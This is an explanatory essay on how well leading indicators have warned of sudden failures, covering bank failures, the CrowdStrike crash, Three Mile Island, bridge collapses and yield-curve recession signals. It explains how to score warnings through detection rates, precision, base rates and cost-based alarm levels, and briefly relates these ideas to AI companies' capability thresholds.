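# How well leading indicators have anticipated sudden failures, and what that implies for AI capability thresholds

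## What an early warning is and how sudden failures come about

A *leading indicator* is a measurement that tends to change before the event it should warn of. Economists use leading indicators to anticipate recessions, bank supervisors use them to anticipate bank failures, and engineers use them to anticipate outages and structural collapses. AI companies now use test results in much the same way, to judge when a model is becoming dangerous. Some failures can be seen coming years ahead, while others come without warning, sometimes even when people are watching closely.

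First City Bank of Florida, a small bank in Fort Walton Beach, made no profit from 2008 until the state closed it in October 2020. US examiners grade banks from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, gave this bank a 5 in May 2009. It gave the same grade at every later examination, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Failed Bank Review* (2021).

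On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small configuration update, which the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes as part of regular operations. The update crashed millions of machines around the world, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. The flaw behind the crash had been in the software since February, and several layers of testing had failed to detect it.

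An *alarm* is the moment an indicator crosses the level that counts as a warning. If that level is a rating of 5, the alarm for First City Bank came in May 2009. *Lead time* is the time between the alarm and the failure, which was more than eleven years for First City. *Response time* is the time people need to put a protective measure in place after the alarm. An alarm is useful only when the lead time is longer than the response time, though both can be short. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on industrial disasters, compares two dams. A few hours' warning preceded the failure of the Teton dam in the United States, and only a few people died, while 3,000 died at the Vaiont dam in Italy, where there was no warning. Even a long lead time does not ensure that protective measures are taken. First City's managers never carried out much of what regulators ordered in October 2009.

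A *miss* is a failure that came with no alarm, or with one too late for anyone to act on. The CrowdStrike crash was a miss. A *false alarm* is an alarm not followed by a failure within a stated period, so the choice of period can change whether an alarm counts as false. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Failed Bank Review* (2026), examiners marked Metropolitan Capital Bank & Trust, in Chicago, down to a 4 in 2018 and back up to a satisfactory 2 in August 2022. The bank failed in January 2026. The 2018 alarm was therefore false if the period is three years, but correct if it is eight. The alarm may also have been correct and the response effective for a while, since regulators put the bank under a formal order in 2019 and its condition improved before it worsened again.

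A *tripwire* is a threshold tied in advance to a specific action. American banking law has a well-developed one called Prompt Corrective Action. It sorts banks into five categories by their capital, the owners' cushion against losses, and requires regulators to step in as a bank drops through them. On one of the ratios it uses, a bank needs 5% to count as well capitalized, and below 3% it is "significantly undercapitalized". A bank enters the bottom category when its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets.

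The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Republic First Bank* (2024) illustrates how such a rule can be precise and still late. Republic First, in Philadelphia, carried many of its bonds at cost, as accounting rules allow when a bank intends to hold bonds until they mature. On 25 April 2024 it declared that it could no longer hold them. It then had to count the losses, which dropped it into the bottom category, and the state closed it the next day. The bonds had lost value earlier, but the accounting rules had kept the loss out of the ratio until then.

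AI companies have written similar rules. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. It is a tripwire only if the company has decided beforehand what action it will take.

### What makes a system complex

How much warning is possible depends partly on how a system's parts fit together. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known account of this after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where over half of the reactor core melted. He distinguished how the parts interact from how much slack there is between them.

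In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact in unexpected ways with a fault near the end. In a complex system, the parts feed back into each other. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage, so a fault in the later stage can affect the earlier one. Perrow used "coupling" to describe how much slack a system has. In a tightly coupled system, the steps cannot wait, only one sequence works and substitutes are scarce. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when part of it fails, the engineers understand what is happening but may still be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can teach a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in ways that no designer planned for and spread before the operators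 understand what is happening.

Four failures combined to cause the accident at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. One was a relief valve that stuck open. The control room indicator read "closed" because it registered only whether a signal had gone out to the valve, not the valve's position. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to switch some off.

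Perrow concluded in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that signals of this kind become warnings only in retrospect, and that the accident was unforeseeable, but some of his own evidence counts against this. An engineer at another utility had described the mechanism in a report that reached the nuclear regulator in November 1977, sixteen months before the accident. Two months before that report arrived, a very similar sequence had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which was running at about nine percent of capacity and escaped damage. Perrow answers that utilities sent the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, and that nobody had a reasonable way of analyzing them. That is a strong point, but it concerns *precision*, the share of alarms that precede a real failure. The information existed among other information that looked just as serious, and a better filter might have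 found it.

Perrow's theory also doesn't cover most disasters. *Accidents, Normal* attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill to ordinary, avoidable mistakes, and treats accidents like Three Mile Island as rare. Some scholars argue that training and learning from experience can keep even complex, tightly coupled systems safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested that view against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear arsenal, and found that Perrow's theory fitted them better.

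Richard Cook, a physician who studied patient safety, gives a related account in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He observes that hazardous systems have many layers of defense, so a single fault rarely brings one down. A catastrophe requires several small faults to combine. Such faults are always present, in a changing mix, but the system keeps running because it has backups and because people adapt by shifting resources to where they expect trouble and preparing ways to retreat. The CrowdStrike crash fits this description closely. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes it to a "confluence" of a mismatch in the code, a missing safety check and a gap in the tests.

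Cook's account seems to imply two problems for anyone designing an indicator, though he does not put them this way. Counting known flaws will not distinguish a system about to fail from a healthy one, because healthy systems are full of flaws too. The system's output may also look steady until it fails, because the operators are working to keep it steady. A measure of how much room they have left to do so would probably be more useful. Cook comes close to this when he writes that operators need to be able to recognize the "edge of the envelope", the region where performance begins to deteriorate or becomes hard to predict.

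Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that every added warning or safeguard makes a system more complicated and may create a new way for it to fail. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Both men also distrust stories people tell after an accident. Cook argues that knowing the outcome makes the earlier signs look far more obvious than they were. *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of federal inspectors who declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a gas leak there in the 1980s. After the leak they returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. The same article points out that investigators who find conditions A and B at the site of an accident seldom look at plants that had A and B but no accident. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether A and B were a warning or just normal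 conditions.

### Three routes to sudden failure

A system can fail suddenly because something triggers a weakness that built up slowly, because a shock arrives from outside, or because a process reinforces itself. Many cases combine these causes, but it is useful to distinguish them because each provides something different to measure beforehand.

The Carola Bridge in Dresden, part of which collapsed on 11 September 2024, is an example of slow weakness. TU Dresden's *Expert opinion on the collapse of the Carola Bridge* (2024) traces the collapse to corrosion that began in the steel during construction, together with fatigue from decades of daily traffic. Because such a weakness exists for years before the collapse, an indicator could in principle detect it early, but only if it measures the right thing. The corrosion was inside the bridge and largely independent of any damage on the surface.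 The city had inspected the bridge by the usual standards, and Bridgeweb reports the investigators' view that those methods could not have reliably predicted the collapse. Listening for the sound of breaking steel might have predicted it.

Banks usually weaken in ways that are easier to measure. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) compares 2,887 American national banks that failed between 1863 and 1934 with banks that survived. Five years before failing, the failed banks already had thinner capital and more bad loans on average, and the gap widened every year. These signs are reliable only if the accounts are honest. Orrick's *FDIC releases audit of causes and response to January 2025 community bank failure* (2026) describes a savings bank that had left at least $20.7 million of deposits out of its main financial system. When examiners added those deposits back, the bank had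 no capital left.

A supervisor can use a good indicator of slowly building weakness to identify which banks or bridges are most likely to fail over the next few years. Even a good indicator cannot predict the date, because the final trigger may be an ordinary event, such as a normal day's traffic on a bridge.

When a shock comes from outside, a system may be in its usual condition until the moment it fails. The container ship Dali lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore on 26 March 2024, and the bridge fell. No measurement of the bridge's steel would have predicted the ship. An indicator can capture exposure, meaning how likely a strike is and how much damage it would do. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) calculated that the bridge's risk of collapse from a ship strike was almost 30 times above the level that national engineering guidance accepts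 for important bridges. Such a figure can justify building protection around a pier years in advance, but not closing the bridge on a particular night.

Perrow noticed that owners like to call such accidents unique, because nobody is liable for a freak event. He was skeptical and cited a US bomber that crashed two miles short of a nuclear plant in Michigan. The Air Force had told its pilots to stay away from the plant, but they routinely flew over it, and someone could have counted those flights.

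Sometimes a second kind of alarm is available once the shock is on its way. Pilots aboard the Dali alerted people on shore, and police stopped traffic onto the bridge, which almost certainly saved drivers' lives. The police did not warn the road crew working on the bridge, and six of the workers died. The Baltimore Banner (2025) put the time available at 89 seconds, which federal investigators thought might have been enough for the crew to drive to a part of the bridge that did not collapse.

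The standard example of a process that feeds on itself is a bank run. Correia and colleagues set out a simple model of one. A bank holds cash *C* and loans *L*, and owes its depositors *D*, which is more than its cash. Each dollar of loans will eventually pay back θ dollars. If too many depositors ask for their money at once, the cash runs out and the bank goes into receivership, where the loans lose a fraction ρ of their value. Two cut-offs follow:

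- Below θ = (*D* − *C*) / *L*, the loans cannot cover what the bank owes, and it fails whatever the depositors do.
- Above θ = (*D* − *C*) / ((1 − ρ)*L*), even the reduced loans cover everyone, so nobody has a reason to run.

Suppose a bank has 10 in cash, 90 in loans and 90 in deposits, and receivership would destroy a tenth of the loans' value. Whatever depositors do, the bank will fail if its loans repay less than about 89 cents on the dollar and survive if they repay more than about 99. Between those levels, it fails only if depositors run. Each depositor should do what they expect the others to do, so the bank could survive or fail with the same accounts.

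So an indicator built on the accounts could show that a bank has entered the range where a run can make it fail, but not whether a run will happen. Theorists disagree about whether the run itself can be predicted. In some versions of the model, a run is triggered by what is in effect a random event that everyone sees. In others, each depositor has a slightly different reading of the bank's health, which leaves a single level of θ below which everybody withdraws. A run would then be predictable, at least for someone who knew that level.

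The limit looks less serious in the historical record than in theory. Failing banks that suffered runs had deteriorated about as much beforehand as failing banks that did not. Correia and colleagues estimate that before deposit insurance only 8% of failures involved a run on an otherwise solvent bank, or 22% if failure destroys a fifth of a bank's value. Runs therefore mostly brought down banks that were already ruined after a slow decline. The Great Depression is a partial exception, because more banks failed at its height than their accounts can explain. A run can also spread from one bank to another. The FDIC Office of Inspector General (2023) attributed the collapse of First Republic Bank to contagion from other banks' failures, so a supervisor watching only First Republic's own books would have missed part of the cause.

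A bank run shortens the time available to respond. Depositors took more than $40 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and its managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. Lang and Saphir (2023) reported that the bank went from operating to being seized in about 36 hours. Supervisors had been noting weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk since 2020. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the failure, they issued a formal finding in November 2022 and planned to downgrade the bank's rating. The bank failed before they had finished the downgrade.

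## How to score a warning indicator

A fair scorer defines the event, the warning window and the alarm level before looking at the outcome. Choosing them afterwards can make almost any indicator look good. For example, the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank counts as a hit if the alarm is the formal finding of November 2022, but as a miss if the alarm is the downgrade, which never came.

The event needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. This is hard for banking crises, because economists disagree about when some of them began. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, tested early warning indicators (EWIs) on 27 economies. They took most of their crisis dates from a published list and left out crises that came purely from losses on foreign loans. They also ignored all signals in the two years after a crisis began, because it makes no sense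 to predict another one so soon. These exclusions are sensible, but a scorer who added them after seeing the results could use them to remove inconvenient cases.

An alarm counts as false if no failure follows within a set window, and the length of that window varies between studies. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's *Leading indicators of currency crises* allows 24 months, while other researchers have used six. The window should also have a minimum lead time, because an alarm that leaves no time to act is a miss. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026), for example, uses a window of three to seven days.

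The alarm level turns a reading into a yes or a no. The Philadelphia Fed describes a forecasting method that gives each of 122 monthly economic series a 1 when it is unusually weak by historical standards and a 0 otherwise. Kaminsky and her colleagues set their levels to balance false signals against missed crises. Choosing a level from past data is legitimate as long as the scorer then tests it on different data.

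The score also depends on whether the scorer counts periods or events. If an alarm sounds every month for a year before a failure, counting periods gives twelve hits and counting events gives one.

### Counting hits and misses

Every period now falls into one of four boxes.

| | A failure follows within the window | No failure follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct silence |

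The *detection rate* is the share of failures that an alarm preceded, or hits divided by hits plus misses. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of quiet periods in which the alarm sounded, or false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct silences. *Precision* is the share of alarms that preceded a failure, or hits divided by all alarms. People often confuse precision with the false-alarm rate. A false-alarm rate of 10% means the alarm sounds in a tenth of quiet periods, but most alarms may still be false.

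These rates describe the indicator at one alarm level. A lower level catches more failures and produces more false alarms. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") shows the whole trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every level. The area under that curve, the *AUC*, equals the chance that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen failing case above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

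Suppose three banks that failed had risk scores of 9, 7 and 4, and five that survived had scores of 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The failed bank has the higher score in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of a failed bank and a survivor, so the AUC is 13/15, or about 0.87. Two indicators can have the same AUC and still perform differently at the thresholds someone would use. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) points out that the full ROC curve contains more information about the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms than the area under it does.

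### Precision and the base rate

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the failure occurs. Suppose an indicator with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate is applied to 10,000 periods.

| | Failure in 12% of periods | Failure in 0.5% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1,080 | 45 |
| Misses | 120 | 5 |
| False alarms | 880 | 995 |
| Correct silences | 7,920 | 8,955 |
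| Precision | about 55% | about 4% |

The indicator distinguishes failing cases from sound ones equally well in both columns. But the second column has so many quiet periods that false alarms in a tenth of them far outnumber the hits.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives a convenient way to calculate the odds of failure after an alarm. The detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the *likelihood ratio*, which is 9 here. The odds after the alarm are the odds before it multiplied by that ratio. At a base rate of 0.5%, the odds start at 1 to 199, so the ratio must be 199 for an alarm to be right half the time. An indicator that still caught 90% of failures would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.45%.

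Pollanen studies the tools that American courts use to flag defendants as likely to commit violence. If 3% of defendants go on to commit violence, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and he puts current tools at roughly 2 to 6. He also proves that rescaling the scores cannot close this gap, because rescaling doesn't change how the defendants are ranked.

AUC doesn't reveal this problem, because it depends only on the two rates that are the same in both columns. The share of periods classified correctly is even less helpful. It is 90% in both columns, but an indicator that never sounded would score 99.5% in the second. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, shows that as events become rarer, correct silences increasingly determine this measure, until detecting failures has almost no effect on it.

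Even so, an alarm with 4% precision can be useful. It raises the estimated chance of failure from 0.5% to 4.3%, which may be enough to justify a minor precaution.

### How little a short record proves

Many of the failures people most want to predict have happened only a few times. Suppose an indicator has preceded all eight failures on record. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of eight detections in a row is (1 − *m*)^8. The largest miss rate that still gives such a run a 5% chance is

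*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

So an indicator with a perfect record over eight failures could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 31% of failures. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has been harmed. In *Detecting a single event*, the health statistician Martin Bland uses 2.5% where the formula above has 5%, which raises the limit for eight failures to about 37%. For records of more than 30 cases with no bad outcome, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons estimate the upper limit as about 3 divided by the number of cases.

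Even one miss greatly raises the true miss rate that a short record could be hiding. The test year in the vineyard study contained eight disease events, and the paper does not treat detecting seven rather than six as proof that one model is better. Detecting seven of eight is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 47%.

The number of failures limits this calculation, however many periods the data cover. Drehmann and Juselius had more than 2,500 quarterly observations for some indicators but only 25 crises. Even an indicator that preceded all 25 could have a true miss rate of 11%. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If banking crises in several countries are part of the same global crisis, they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated crises. If a type of failure has never happened, there are no detections or misses to count, so the miss rate could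 be anything from 0 to 100%.

### Lead time and response time

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a review of warnings about climate tipping points, divides response time into the time needed to reach a decision and the time before the resulting action takes effect. An indicator's lead time should be compared with the total, but people often forget to count the time needed to decide.

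Bank regulators need early warning because they are slow to act and their measures are slow to take effect. The data arrive late, and officials usually watch a trend for some time before they act on it. Under the international rules that Drehmann and Juselius discuss, banks then have a year to comply when regulators raise their capital requirements. The two economists therefore want a signal at least one and a half to two years before a crisis, but no more than about five years before. Booms are popular, and officials who restrain one too early face political pressure that can weaken the measures. The economists also prefer a signal that stays on once it starts, because one that switches on and off makes it unclear whether officials should act.

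An average lead time can hide variation that makes an indicator much less useful. Suppose one indicator gave warning 11, 12, 12 and 13 months before four failures, and another gave warning 2, 4, 18 and 24 months before. Both have an average lead time of 12 months. If the response takes six months, the first indicator gave enough time in all four cases. The second was too late twice, and in the other two cases the precaution was ready a year or more before it was needed. Someone using the second indicator cannot tell at the time of a warning whether the lead time will be short or long. They have to respond as fast as possible and then be prepared to keep the precaution in place for a long time, perhaps while others argue that the alarm was false.

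A scorer should therefore report the shortest lead and the spread as well as the average, which usually leaves out the misses. The vineyard paper discloses that it calculates mean lead time over detected events only, measured from the earliest valid alert. An indicator that caught only the slowest, most obvious failures could have an excellent average by that method.

### Choosing the alarm level from costs

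The choice of alarm level should start from what the alarm is for. Statisticians sometimes instead choose the level whose point on the ROC curve is closest to perfect detection with no false alarms. This treats a rise in the miss rate as being as bad as the same rise in the false-alarm rate, which is seldom right.

Let *p* be the probability of failure, *K* the cost of a precaution, and *A* the loss that the precaution would avert if the failure came. Acting costs *K* for certain and saves *p* × *A* on average. It is therefore worth acting when

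*p* > *K* / *A*.

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather forecasts, uses the standard version of this rule, in which the precaution averts the whole loss. That version goes back to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Drehmann and Juselius allow for a precaution that averts only part of the loss, which is more realistic for banks, since extra capital may soften a crisis without preventing it.

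Suppose a failure would cost $100 million, and a $2 million precaution would avert 40% of that loss, or $40 million. The operator should take the precaution when the probability of failure exceeds 2/40, or 5%. The indicator detects 90% of failures and gives false alarms in 10% of periods without one. If failures occur in 12% of periods, the probability of failure is 55% after an alarm and about 1.5% otherwise, so the operator should take the precaution only after an alarm. This policy costs an average of $8.1 million per period, including losses from failures. Always taking the precaution would cost $9.2 million, never taking it $12 million, and taking it with perfect foresight $7.4 million. Compared with always taking the precaution, which is the better fixed policy, using the indicator saves about 64% as much as perfect foresight would. Weather forecasters call this share the *relative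 economic value*.

If failures occur in only 0.5% of periods, an alarm raises the probability to 4.3%, still below the 5% cut-off. An operator who acted on the alarm would lose about $528,000 per period on average, compared with $500,000 for one who ignored it. If the precaution cost $1 million, the cut-off would be 2.5% and the same alarm would be worth acting on.

To set the alarm level itself, the operator estimates the probability of failure at each reading and puts the alarm where that probability reaches *K* / *A*. The ROC curve gives the same answer in another form. A false alarm wastes *K*. A miss costs *A* − *K* more than it had to, because, as *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) explains, even someone with a perfect forecast would have paid for the precaution. If *b* is the base rate, lowering the level is worthwhile as long as each extra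 percentage point of false-alarm rate increases the detection rate by more than

((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*K* / (*A* − *K*)) percentage points.

With the $2 million precaution, this is about 0.4 points when failures occur in 12% of periods and more than 10 points when they occur in 0.5%. The alarm for the rarer failure should be much harder to set off, unless that failure would also cause a much larger loss.

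The rule depends on the probabilities being *calibrated*, meaning that failures follow about 5% of the readings rated at 5%. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) reports the highest value that any of the tested levels could have achieved at each cost ratio, rather than applying the simple cut-off. That value is an upper limit, because a highway agency has to choose its level before the winter.

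Costs can be harder to estimate than probabilities. Drehmann and Juselius cite a simulation in which realistic assumptions about banking crises justified preferences ranging from caring almost entirely about misses to caring almost entirely about false alarms. They therefore rank indicators by AUC, which doesn't require cost estimates. AUC is reasonable for comparing indicators, but it cannot set an alarm threshold. Anyone who sets one assumes some ratio of costs, even if they don't state it. For example, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* suggests that analysts should in practice predict a crisis once its probability exceeds 20–30%. Under the cost rule, that threshold makes sense if acting averts losses roughly three to five times as large as the cost of acting.

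### Errors that flatter a record

Governments revise economic figures for months or years after publishing them. Testing an indicator on today's figures can therefore give it information that nobody had when the decision was due, a known problem with recession indicators. A strong sign of this problem is a write-up that never states when each figure became available. Drehmann and Juselius partly avoid it by calculating each quarter's trend only from data up to that quarter. They could not get unrevised figures for the many countries they studied, so they rely on American evidence that revisions to credit and output matter little for this purpose.

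Researchers can also choose an indicator because it would have predicted failures they already know about. If 100 useless indicators each sound at random half the time, the chance that at least one of them sounds before all of eight failures is about one in three. Its false alarms would show that it is useless, but a researcher who can also adjust the alarm level and the time window has many ways to remove them. The usual sign of this kind of selection is a record that looks excellent up to publication and poor afterwards.

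The remedy is to test on later events. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* fits its models to 15 countries' data for 1991–2010 and then predicts later crises. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison extended Kaminsky and her colleagues' system and tested it on the crises of 1997–98. It did fairly well on some but had several weaknesses.

A study that covers only failures, as many accident investigations do, leaves the right-hand column of the table of outcomes empty, so it can produce a detection rate but not a false-alarm rate or precision. A claim such as "nine of the last ten collapses showed this sign" has this problem if it doesn't include how many sound systems showed the sign too. Selecting failures can also create the appearance of a signal. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings found that simulated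 populations that had collapsed purely by chance showed supposed signs of an approaching tipping point.

The last common error is using a prediction window that is too long or has no end. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that nobody can test a prediction without a time limit, because no date would ever prove it wrong. Even with a fixed window, an alarm can be right by chance. In Drehmann and Juselius's sample, a country has a crisis about once every 20 to 25 years, so a random alarm has a 20–25% chance of being followed by a crisis within five years.

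They found a clear case of this with economic growth. When they scored growth on whether a crisis came at any time in the next five years, its AUC was 0.75, which looks respectable. When they scored each quarter before a crisis separately, growth was mostly no better than guessing. Its AUC fell below 0.5 just before crises, because growth was by then slowing and the rule treated high growth as the danger sign. A scorer can check for this problem by shortening the window and seeing whether the result holds. When a forecaster sets no window at all, the sign is that they answer every false alarm by insisting that the failure is still coming.

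## Recession indicators

A recession is a broad fall in economic activity that lasts more than a few months. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, decides when each one began and ended. Forecasters therefore agree on the event they are trying to predict, whereas economists do not agree on what counts as a banking crisis. Forecasters have tested dozens of indicators against the committee's dates, and the best known is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

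### Why interest rates should give a warning

The US government borrows for periods of a few weeks to 30 years. The *yield curve* plots the interest rate it pays against the length of the loan. Lenders usually want a higher rate for tying up their money longer, so the curve normally slopes upward. Economists measure the slope with a *spread*, most often the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate. When the spread is negative, the curve is *inverted*.

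Estrella and Mishkin's *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions* gives two reasons why a low spread between long-term and short-term interest rates should precede a recession. First, when the central bank raises short-term rates, it narrows the spread and also slows the economy. Second, long-term rates reflect investors' expectations about future growth and inflation. Investors who foresee a recession expect the central bank to cut rates, and that expectation lowers the ten-year rate today.

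Suppose the three-month rate is 5%, and investors expect it to stay there for a year and then average 3% for nine years. Their expected average over the decade is 3.2%. If they also want an extra half point for locking up their money, the ten-year rate is 3.7% and the yield curve is inverted. If they want an extra two points, the ten-year rate is 5.2% and the curve is not inverted, although they expect the same fall in rates. The spread between the two rates therefore depends on this premium as well as on the forecast. The forecast is also ambiguous, since investors may expect lower rates only because they think inflation will subside.

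Theory suggests only that a lower yield spread should mean weaker growth, and nothing in it makes zero a special level. Estrella (2005), in *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator*, acknowledged that no theory connects recessions with inversions in particular.

### From a spread to a probability

Estrella and Mishkin used a *probit model*, which converts any value of the spread into a probability between 0 and 1. It has the form

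*P* = Φ(*a* + *b* × *S*),

where *S* is the spread in percentage points, averaged over a quarter, and *P* is the probability that the economy will be in recession four quarters later. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The researcher chooses the *a* and *b* that best fit the history of recessions. Estrella and Mishkin fitted the model to data from 1960 to early 1995, and the table of probabilities they published corresponds to roughly *a* = −0.67 and *b* = −0.81.

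| Spread (percentage points) | Probability of recession four quarters later |
|---|---|
| 1.21 | 5% |
| 0.76 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 25% |
| −0.82 | 50% |
| −2.40 | 90% |

In early 1981 the yield spread averaged −2.18 percentage points, which implied an 86.5% probability of recession a year later, and the economy was in recession at that point. A yield curve that has only just inverted implies a probability of about 25%. That is a strong signal, because the model's estimates usually stay below 10% outside recessions, but a recession at that particular date is still unlikely.

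To test the model, Estrella and Mishkin fitted it only to data from before each forecast, then added a quarter and repeated the process. They compared the spread with stock prices and two indexes that combine several leading indicators. One quarter ahead, the indexes did best. From two quarters onward the spread did best, and at six quarters the other three had no forecasting ability. The spread's longer lead time is useful because economic policy takes a long time to work. A fuller study, *Predicting U.S. recessions* (Estrella and Mishkin, 1996), found that beyond one quarter the spread typically did better alone than combined with other variables.

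### The American record

The table below covers every US recession since 1957. The lead is the time from the first month in which the ten-year rate averaged less than the three-month rate to the first month of the recession.

| Curve inverted | Recession began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No inversion | September 1957 | Miss |
| No inversion | May 1960 | Miss |
| Late 1966 | No recession | False alarm |
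| December 1968 | January 1970 | 13 months' lead |
| June 1973 | December 1973 | 6 months |
| November 1978 | February 1980 | 15 months |
| October 1980 | August 1981 | 10 months |
| June 1989 | August 1990 | 14 months |
| July 2000 | April 2001 | 9 months |
| August 2006 | January 2008 | 17 months |
| May 2019 | March 2020 | 10 months, but a pandemic caused the recession |
| November 2022 | No recession | False alarm |

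BMO's *The Yield Curve… Again* (2024), a Canadian bank's review of the same record, likewise gives leads of 6 to 17 months for the seven recessions from 1970 to 2008, with an average of 12. Seven detections in a row are still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 35%. The leads also vary too much to time preparations reliably. Someone who needed nine months to prepare would have been too late in 1973, and someone who reacted to the inversion of August 2006 would have waited nearly a year and a half for the recession to start.

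Estrella wrote in 2005 that the yield curve had predicted "essentially every" recession since 1950, which seems to contradict the two misses. The discrepancy is probably due to the threshold used for a warning. The spread gave much weaker signals before the recessions of the 1950s, as Estrella and Mishkin acknowledged, even though those recessions were not mild. A threshold somewhat above zero might have caught more of them. But Estrella also reports that the spread fell to 0.42 points in one episode of the 1990s and to 0.12 in another, and the economy kept growing both times, so a higher threshold could have added two false alarms.

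The choice of interest rates can also change the score. The Cleveland Fed's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth* lists the very flat curve of late 1998 as a false alarm. The ten-year rate didn't average less than the three-month rate in any month that year, but it averaged 0.02 points less than the two-year rate in June only. Whether 1998 counts against the yield curve therefore depends on which rates are compared.

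The 2019 inversion is harder to classify. The Cleveland Fed counts the 2020 recession among those the curve predicted, while BMO leaves it out. Under a strict scoring rule the inversion is a hit, since a recession followed within the usual period. But bond investors in May 2019 could not have known about COVID-19, and nobody can tell whether a recession would have come without it. BMO's choice seems better for testing whether the indicator works for the reasons economists give. On that basis, seven of nine alarms were right, and the curve predicted seven of nine recessions.

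### The false alarm of 2022–2024

The ten-year rate fell below the two-year rate in July 2022 and below the three-month rate that November. Based on earlier lead times, a recession should have begun by the middle of 2024, but the US economy grew at a 3.0% annual rate in the second quarter of that year. In August 2024 the yield curve was still inverted by 1.32 points, and the New York Fed's version of the probit model put the chance of a recession within a year at 62%, according to BMO, but no recession came. Econbrowser's blog post *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reported that output had grown at an annual rate of more than 4% in the third quarter of 2026.

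BMO gives several reasons why the curve may now invert more easily. Investors expect lower short-term rates over the long run than they once did. The Federal Reserve's formal inflation target, adopted in 2012, made them less worried about inflation, and its purchases of long-term bonds pushed long-term rates down further. Each of these changes lowers the ten-year rate without making a recession more likely, as a smaller premium does in the example above.

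These explanations are plausible, but people offered similar ones before recessions that the curve correctly predicted. Around 1999 and 2000, some analysts worried that federal budget surpluses were distorting the signal by changing the supply of government bonds. The curve inverted in 2000 and a recession followed. Dismissing the signal would have been wrong then and right in 2022, and it is not obvious how anyone could have told the two cases apart beforehand. It is also possible that a recession was coming after the 2022 inversion and policy averted it.

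After the original deadline passed without a recession, some analysts argued that the more immediate warning comes when an inverted curve returns to normal. BMO found that the curve based on ten-year and three-month rates had done so before only three of the previous nine recessions. The curve based on ten-year and two-year rates returned to normal in September 2024, which implied a recession by July 2025 at the latest, but none came.

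Chen's *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?* examined the United States and seven other rich countries. The curve inverted in 2022 in all of them except Japan, but recessions did not consistently follow. Adding the share of income that households and firms spend on servicing debt to a yield-curve model improved the forecasts for 2022 to early 2026 in five of the eight countries, including the United States, and worsened them in the other three. The American improvement is weak evidence that debt servicing helps predict recessions, because the United States had no recession in those years and any addition that lowered the predicted probability would have improved the score.

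### The composite index and the problem of revised data

Some economists combine many indicators because they expect the individual errors to partly cancel out. The Leading Economic Index has ten components, including factory working hours, new claims for unemployment benefits, building permits, stock prices, consumer expectations and an interest-rate spread. The Conference Board (2026), the business research group that publishes the index, says it leads turning points in the economy by around seven months.

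The index often dips without a recession, so the group uses a stricter rule for an alarm. At least half of the components must be weakening, and the index must have fallen over six months at an annual rate of more than 4.3%. The rule's most recent alarm came in August or September 2025. (The Conference Board gave August as the signal's last month in its release for December 2025, but referred to a September signal in its release for March 2026.) Seven months later, in the spring of 2026, the economy was not in recession. In July 2026 the index's six-month growth turned positive for the first time in more than four years. The economy had grown during those years, and one possible reason the index didn't reflect this is that four of its ten components measure manufacturing hours or orders, while manufacturing is now a small part of the American economy.

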